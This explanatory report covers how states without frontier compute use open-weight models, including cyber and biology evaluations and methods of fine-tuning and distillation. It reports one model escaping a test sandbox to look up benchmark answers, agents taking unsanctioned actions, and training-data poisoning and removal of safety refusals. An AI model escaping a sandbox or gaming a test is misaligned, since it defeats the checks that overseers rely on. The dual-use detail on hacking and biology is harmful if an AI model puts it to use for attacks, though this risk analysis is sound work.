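# How states without frontier compute affect catastrophic AI risk through open-weight models and military use

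## Which states lack frontier compute, and how could they affect catastrophic risk?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, because nobody else has assembled enough specialised chips. About 190 other states still use AI. Some rent access to American or Chinese models over the internet. Many also download published models and adapt them for uses from translating official documents to planning military operations. These states do not build the strongest systems or decide who gets them, so how much they add to catastrophic risk depends on what they can do with models that others have built.

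### Training a model and running one

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Further training, much of it by trial and reward, teaches the model to follow instructions. Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that the main training run takes six FLOP per active parameter per token.

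A country has frontier compute when it controls enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold for such a model at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. South Korea's A.X K1, which SK Telecom and its partners built with government support, used about a fiftieth of that. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on about ten trillion tokens using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Outside estimates also put the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below the SB 53 threshold, according to *Mapping General-Purpose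 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

Running a finished model, known as inference, takes far less compute than training one. The weights of A.X K1 fill about 520 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An H200 chip holds about 140 gigabytes, so one server with eight of them is enough. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least twenty H200s, or three servers. Many states that could never train a model of that size can afford three servers. Serving millions of people or running thousands of copies at once takes far more hardware, so a shortage of chips still limits how widely a state can use a model.

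This helps a state without chips only if developers release their weights. Some developers keep their models closed, so customers must send requests to the company's servers, where the company can refuse them, log them or close the account. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, a delay known as the open-weight lag. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, including refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and the new owner can try to remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data. The new owner can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

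### Where the chips are

The usual claim is that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) repeats this figure from CNAS. It goes back to a single data set from the research group Epoch AI, which found in May 2025 that about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. A GPU cluster is a large group of AI chips wired together.

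In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and production data to put the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, compared with 10 percent in the older estimate. The older estimate measures known clusters and the newer one measures flows of chips, so the difference is not evidence that the rest of the world is catching up.

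Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI compute in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as the unit of measurement. If the 18 percent share outside the United States and China holds for the whole stock, that is about 3.6 million H100s, spread across many states. These states don't always control the chips on their soil, because five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch's estimate, and run data centres in many countries. Hardly any of the 3.6 million is used to train very large models. Dror Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models.

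According to the Carnegie Endowment, Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one American cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that Africa and Latin America together have 3 percent of the world's AI compute, and that only 32 countries host a data centre specialised for AI.

China is also far behind the United States in compute, with three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). It still belongs in the same group as the United States because its companies train models that come close to the best American ones, and no company outside the two countries does.

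### Four groups of states

States without frontier compute include France and North Korea, which have little else in common. Dividing these states roughly into four groups is more useful than treating them as one. Seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states fall into these groups.

| Group | Examples | Members with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Rich US allies with their own AI developers | France, United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Israel | France, United Kingdom, Israel (undeclared) |
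| Fast builders | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India | India |
| Sanctioned states | Russia, Iran, North Korea | Russia, North Korea |
| States that mainly import AI | Most of Africa and Latin America, much of Asia | Pakistan |

The rich allies have engineers, money and companies that train their own models. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to a South Korean science ministry count cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. But these states still depend on American suppliers. Brookings also notes that Mistral, the strongest European developer, relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. The United Kingdom is a borderline case because Google DeepMind, a leading frontier developer,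 has its head office in London, but an American parent owns the company and its chips.

Among the fast builders, the Gulf states have cheap energy and capital, and India has a huge market and many government projects under way. Two projects in the CNAS index show roughly how far this group is ahead of the importers. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which the American company Oracle operates, has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion, while a shared facility in Cape Town for African universities has a grant of about $4.2 million.

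Sanctioned states are those that other governments bar from buying advanced chips or AI services. Their chip holdings are hard to estimate because customs records, which Epoch's newer figures rely on, are a poor guide to what a state has bought through intermediaries. The other groups lack chips mostly because they lack money, energy or skill, while sanctioned states are also denied them by the policy of the United States and its allies. Of all the groups, sanctioned states have the least reason to cooperate with those governments.

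Most writing on the subject uses the term "middle powers", which fits only some of the states in the table. Some authors reserve it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues instead define an AI middle power as any jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation still affects how others deploy models. Their definition includes Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, and it fits the rich allies, the fast builders and many importers. It does not fit North Korea, whose market doesn't matter to AI companies. Russia is harder to classify. Its arsenal and permanent seat on the UN Security Council make it more than a middle power, but sanctions have cut it off from the leading American developers, and its domestic rules give it little influence over them. An account of risk that covered only middle powers would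 leave out Russia and North Korea, two nuclear-armed states with strong motives to put downloaded models to hostile use.

### Sovereign AI and borrowed weights

Many of these governments want to depend less on foreign AI. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises a workshop held that month, where experts observed that the reaction abroad was mostly about an American "kill switch" and much less about the dangerous capabilities behind the order.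 The US CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data, which Chatham House cites as one reason governments are turning to domestic computing and open models.

The usual response is a "sovereign AI" project, which CNAS defines as a government-backed initiative explicitly tied to national strategic interests, with material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. Its index listed one such project in January 2023. By mid-2026 it listed 184, in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Forty percent of those countries back only one project, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of all disclosed investment. That total includes both money already spent and plans that governments have only announced.

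About 59 percent of the projects concern infrastructure and 32 percent concern models. Many of these sovereign AI models are built on weights that someone else trained. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), by a co-author of the index, gives the clearest breakdown, with data to January 2026. Of 50 model projects, 40 disclosed how they built their model. Seventeen trained from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and four did both. So 23 of the 40, a little over half, used existing weights at least in part. For June 2026, CNAS lists about 63 model projects, of which 25 name a base model and 21 trained from scratch. Its August commentary puts the share trained from scratch at about 40 percent, which does not follow from those counts. Because many projects do not name a base model, the true share that used existing weights could be well above half or somewhat below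 it.

Only a few companies supply the base models. Of the 25 projects that name a base, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta, including national models in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile. Poland and Bulgaria built on Mistral. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Qwen, from China's Alibaba, though most of these countries also work closely with the US government. Future projects may have fewer strong models to build on, since Meta and Alibaba have both signalled that they will keep more of their best models closed.

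The models these states train from scratch are still small. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. On present evidence, the strongest model available to a government will usually be one it downloaded or rented. These states also supply open weights. Chavez found that 43 of the 50 model projects had released their own weights or promised to, so whatever a ministry adds to a borrowed model usually becomes available to everyone else.

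### Catastrophic risk and five routes to it

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, war between nuclear powers or lasting loss of human control over AI. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, contains one of the few legal definitions, and its bar is much lower. The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things in that incident:

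- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The list is a fair guide to what worries legislators, but it has gaps when applied to other states. It does not mention war, and the definition concerns frontier developers and their models. However many people might die as a result, a defence ministry that adapts a model below the 10^26 threshold therefore does not create a "catastrophic risk" as the law defines it.

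The relevant measure for any of these harms is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what the actor could cause without it. Russia, for example, could destroy cities long before language models were available. States without frontier compute could increase the danger in four ways and reduce it in a fifth.

1. Deliberate attack. A government, or a group under its protection, uses an adapted model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to disable another country's power, water or hospitals.
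2. Military escalation. Commanders rely on a model that misreads an opponent or leaves them less time to think, and a limited clash grows into a large war, possibly between nuclear powers such as India and Pakistan.
3. Manipulation of publics. Cheap and convincing propaganda inflames a crisis or wears down trust in governments, which would seldom cause mass death by itself but could make war more likely.
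4. Loss of control over poorly tested systems. An agency connects a downloaded model to sensitive networks without the means to test it, and the model acts outside its instructions; in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which does have the means, reported nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten evaluation runs, as Schwab and colleagues recount.
5. Weakening or strengthening international rules. These states cast nearly all the votes in the United Nations General Assembly, and they can shelter developers from strict rules elsewhere or help to make such rules general.

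## How capable are the models that any state can download?

In December 2026, the strongest model a government could download was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It performed about as well as the best public closed model had three months earlier. In most hacking tests, the lag was four to seven months. There is much less public evidence for biology.

### The lag in general ability

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by counting the days between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to score as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different ages on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.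 The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Lags for older flagship releases fall in the same range, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Other measures give similar figures. On its own index of general capability, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, a difference about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can finish half the time, and finds a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so with that lag they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla's fit has open models doubling their task length faster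 than closed ones, every 3.9 months, but Epoch's average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on eight private and nine public benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six on the public ones. A developer can tune a model towards a public test, on purpose or not, and the gain may not carry over to other work. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, suspects this of Kimi K3, which he found strong on the standard tests but brittle. Developers' own charts need the same caution. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and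 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra, which would mean almost no lag.

All these figures count from public release. As Raschka notes, the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to their internal models could be larger. The figures also assume that the user can run the largest open models, which takes about three servers for Kimi K3. A user with less hardware is further behind. As of August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. So a ministry with a few servers might be three or four months behind the public frontier, and one with only a good gaming computer might be up to a year behind.

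### Hacking: the July 2026 tests

A model's general ability is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skill directly since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways.

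One test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, reverse engineering, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. AISI gave each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

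The other test, The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must plan and carry out the rest alone. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking skill even when it came out.

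AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months. Its earlier estimate, based on internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, was six to ten months. The new range applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the long attack.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can retry freely could therefore make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. On narrow tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On those that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open models through other providers,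 so the real costs may differ.

AISI lists several limits to its results. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has fewer such simulations and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The simulated network has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about any other capability.

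Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. They used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses on the target (arbitrary code execution). The results below come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the closed models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's lack of code execution, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

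| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. UK AISI and CAISI still concluded from this one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

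### Why the two tests seem to disagree

The four-month lag in AISI's earlier study looks much smaller than the gap in the joint test, zero successes against twenty, mainly because the two used different measures. AISI's earlier study identified which older closed model an open one had caught up with and measured the lag in time. The joint test compared Kimi K3's performance with that of the best closed models of the day, which had just improved sharply. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded.

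If Kimi K3 was also four to seven months behind in July, the closed models that matched it would date from between December 2025 and March 2026, before the jump. That would explain why it fell far short of the July frontier. When closed models improve faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. AISI had warned in its study that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

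Task difficulty also affects the results. Only eight of AISI's 70 narrow tasks are at expert level, whereas ExploitBench rewards the hardest stages of building an attack. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, shows the same split between easier and harder tasks. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but it produced no verified solution on Irregular's harder set, FrontierCyber.

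The Decoder offers another explanation for Kimi K3's weak results. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on that model's outputs would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is conjecture and depends on the accusation being true. Any such handicap was also temporary, since Moonshot's next model caught up on long attacks within months.

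The table also overstates the gap that a hostile government faces in practice. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public uses these models with the safeguards on. A sanctioned state's hackers must therefore choose between a weaker model that does whatever they ask and a stronger one whose developer can stop them.

### What later models can do

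Open models had improved again by October 2026, when *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. Lee and Barry work at Epoch AI, which put the lag in general ability at four months, so by Epoch's numbers open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which resembled a six-month-old closed model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking. The measured lag evidently depends a good deal on the tests chosen, so a two-month difference between estimates means little.

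When developers of open-source software fix a security flaw, the fix often appears in the public code before users receive the update. During this patch gap, anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 try this on Firefox. It produced working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce and needed one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the test as controlled and put Firefox's users at more than 200 million. In a similar exercise, Anthropic found that its closed model Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches. The two results count different things, so they don't show how far the open model lags behind the closed one, but the open model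 was clearly doing the same kind of work.

The most recent measurement, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger security measures than the old ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, which represents the closed frontier of June 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had cut hacking material from the training data, but the model still reached this level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

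AISI concludes that the gap between open models and the frontier has stayed roughly the same while open models have become more capable. At least for long network attacks, the abilities that set off international warnings in April were therefore available for download by November. For a state that wants to attack a particular hospital or grid, the absolute level of ability matters more than the gap, because the target's defences may not improve as fast as frontier models.

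### Biology

OpenAI published the best-known worst-case study in August 2025, alongside its open-weight gpt-oss models. Before the release, it fine-tuned the model for harmful use, as a determined attacker might, and tested its capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the biology results. On a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (the practical know-how that laboratory staff pick up by experience), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

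Two other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed comparably on the same test. By Zhang's account, OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. The addition was probably small, because anyone could already download models about as good. But if developers apply this reasoning to every release, small additions could add up to a large one over two years.

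Later evidence comes mostly from closed models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models up to October 2025. People with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38 percent on open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored about 60 percent higher. These models were also up to 90 percent better than experts at helping to fix failed experiments.

AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A success rate of 10 percent with only the internet would rise to about 34 percent with a model, and a rate of 1 percent would rise to about 4.5 percent.

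Turning a feasible protocol into a weapon still requires someone to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work, produce the agent in quantity and spread it. AISI found that models could retrieve the genetic sequences for a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to design one from start to finish.

This work has not produced an estimate of how far open models lag in biology that is as careful as AISI's estimate for hacking. In general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from September 2026, almost a year after the newest models in AISI's report. If biology follows general ability, any state can now download a better biology assistant than the ones AISI tested. The evidence doesn't show whether it does, and a developer can weaken the link by leaving biological material out of the training data. There is little evidence on how open models behave, but CAISI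 found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Whoever runs the model can also remove its refusals.

States with existing weapons programmes are a separate concern. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is weak evidence that the model would help them. But Opus 4.6 was a closed model that Anthropic could monitor, and open models have since surpassed its general capability.

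### What a model adds for three kinds of user

One way to estimate marginal risk is to compare expected harm with and without the model, where expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the damage from a success. The baseline, expected harm without the model, is the hardest part to establish, and Zhang notes that researchers often cannot agree on one. He proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Of these, a downloaded model mostly supplies technical sophistication and knowledge of the field.

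A state with a strong cyber service and weapons laboratories, such as Russia or France, already employs people who can do most of what the tests measure, and Kimi K3's July results would not have impressed them. Better technique adds little for such a state, but more attempts could add a lot. If a service mounts 20 operations a year and half succeed, a model that raises the success rate to 60 percent adds two successes, while one that lets the same staff mount 40 operations at the old rate adds ten. The Firefox result points to this second effect. According to Anthropic, working back from a patch to an attack has historically been the step most limited by a shortage of reverse engineers, and even a large service has a limited number of them.

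Such a state gains less in biology. It has trained staff, equipment and time, so the finding about novices hardly applies to it. Faster troubleshooting might shorten a programme, which is the possibility Anthropic could not exclude. But fear of retaliation, and of its own weapon spreading back to its population, is the main restraint on a state that already has nuclear weapons or could make a biological one, and a language model doesn't change either risk.

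A small state with no cyber service or weapons laboratories starts from a much lower baseline. It has a budget, officials who can work on a project for years, and police who will not arrest them, but it lacks skill. In hacking, a downloaded model can now supply much of that skill. With three servers, such a government could run attacks on poorly defended company networks that it previously lacked the staff for. It would still have to get into the network, know what to do there, and cope with defenders who fight back, which no published test of these models includes. Such attacks could close a hospital or a port, but causing mass death would require many at once or an unusually fragile target.

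If the small state wanted biological weapons, it would gain little from the model except advice. Even with a good protocol, it would need a secure laboratory and trained staff. It could acquire both with money and several years, and the model would then replace some of the expertise it would otherwise have to recruit abroad, where foreign intelligence services might notice.

The third user is a group that a state arms. Such a group can download a model without any government's help, and criminals are already interested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be made to help them. The state can add what the model cannot provide, such as money, shelter, stolen passwords, laboratory materials and time. The group may also be harder to deter than the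 state, and the state can hope to escape blame for what the group does.

The model therefore helps most when an actor lacks only skill. In hacking, it expands the small state's abilities the most, but the strong state probably carries out the most additional attacks. In biology, the worst case is an armed group with access to a state's materials and equipment but few trained scientists. This is also the least documented of the three cases. State sponsors have reasons to withhold such materials, since they could be among the victims, and the tests described here measured models or lone novices, never a group with access to a laboratory.

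### The objection that states are already capable

For the most part, a downloaded model adds little to the biological and nuclear weapons capabilities of the strongest states without frontier compute, which had weapons scientists long before language models. These states also had hackers, but a model adds more to hacking, because capability there depends on how many operations skilled people have time for, and getting a working browser attack for $1,000 lets them carry out many more. Most states without frontier compute never had a serious offensive hacking service, so a model can give them capabilities they lacked.

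Real attacks would be better evidence than tests, but they are hard to attribute. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered his position after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which he took as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also saw the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working. Disclosure counts measure how fast people are finding flaws, not how many of them a government exploited with a downloaded model.

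Defenders use the same models, which should offset some of the added risk. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems. Not all defenders have that access. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and the American licensing order of June 2026 showed how suddenly foreign users can lose access. A bank or ministry without early access gets no head start in finding flaws in its own systems, because attackers get the model on the same day.

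## How does a state adapt a downloaded model, and what happens to its safeguards?

A downloaded model is trained for general use. It has not been trained on a ministry's case files, and it may write poorly in the country's smaller languages. To make it useful, the ministry's engineers choose a base model, host it on their own machines, fine-tune it on their own data, connect it to documents and tools, and shrink it if it has to run on small devices. Most of this work is cheap, and it also strips away safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

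### Choosing and hosting a model

A state's hardware usually determines how it runs a model. Governments without advanced chips either run a small model on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign provider, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, as a sign that the market for small models is growing. The family's smaller models circulated with official deployment instructions and compressed versions for local use.

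Kimi K3's weights came with a restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports, but a licence would constrain a French ministry more than a North Korean one. Engineers who adapt a downloaded model also inherit whatever earlier developers put into it, on purpose or not. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

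Hosting a model means loading its weights into the memory of a server's chips and keeping them there. Take a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter:

2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, so the model needs two servers, compared with three at one byte per parameter. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has more than two terabytes, so the model fits on one and leaves several hundred gigabytes for the text it is processing. Storing parameters at lower precision usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

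The state doesn't have to write all the software itself. Along with Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot published parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

### Fine-tuning on the state's own data

In full fine-tuning, engineers continue the model's training on new examples and let every parameter change. The rule of thumb for training compute applies here as well: six FLOP per active parameter per token. Suppose a ministry has a model with 32 billion parameters, all of them active, and 100 million tokens of its own text, which is about 75 million words of English:

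6 × (32 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP

An H100-class chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization, it performs 4 × 10^14, so the job takes a little over 13 hours. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the ministry pays about $40. The job uses about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into South Korea's A.X K1 and a five-millionth of the compute threshold in California's law.

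Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. The training program has to store the weights, the planned change to each parameter, and a running record of earlier changes. Together these commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 gigabytes for this model, which is more than six H100s can hold. The ministry would use a server with eight chips and finish training in under two hours. Collecting and cleaning 100 million tokens of good text would take much longer.

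Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the memory cost. A model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The engineer picks the rank r, which is usually small, such as 16, and a constant α that scales the correction. Training changes only A and B. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns and a rank of 16, W holds 25 million numbers, while A and B together hold 160,000, or 0.64 percent as many.

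At that ratio, the correction for a 32-billion-parameter model is a file of about 400 megabytes, which one agency can easily send to another. If the engineers store the original weights at 4 bits, the training fits on a single H100. LoRA works well for changing a model's style, vocabulary or willingness to do a task, but it is usually worse than full fine-tuning at teaching a large body of new knowledge.

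### Connecting it to documents and tools

A ministry can also give a model new facts without changing its weights. In retrieval, a search program finds passages in the ministry's files that are relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. This suits information that changes every week, such as stock levels or troop positions, because the model doesn't need retraining when the files change.

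Models use tools in a similar way. The model writes a command in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. A model that does this repeatedly to complete a task is an agent. Much of the software for building agents is public, including software for attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names PentAGI, an offensive hacking framework that anyone can download. PentAGI reproduces much of the set-up that a suspected state-sponsored campaign used for autonomous attacks in 2025.

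Tools also give a model more ways to do damage by accident. Constantin recounts that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. An agency that connects the same model to its own network must build and monitor its own sandbox.

### Shrinking it, and how distillation works

A large model has to be shrunk to run on a drone or a field laptop. The quickest way is quantisation, storing each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for a good gaming graphics card. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, and Gomes notes that no cloud provider can monitor them there.

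For anything smaller, engineers need a model with fewer parameters, and distillation is a good way to make one. A large "teacher" model and a small "student" read the same text. At each position, both assign a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which the loss function measures:

L = Σ q(v) · log[q(v) / p(v)]

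Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives each 0.5, the loss is about 0.08. The loss is zero when the two models' probabilities match. The student therefore learns the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives as well as its most likely token.

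This version requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which anyone who hosts an open-weight model has. Customers of a closed model often see only the text it writes, so they use a simpler loss:

L = −Σ log p(y)

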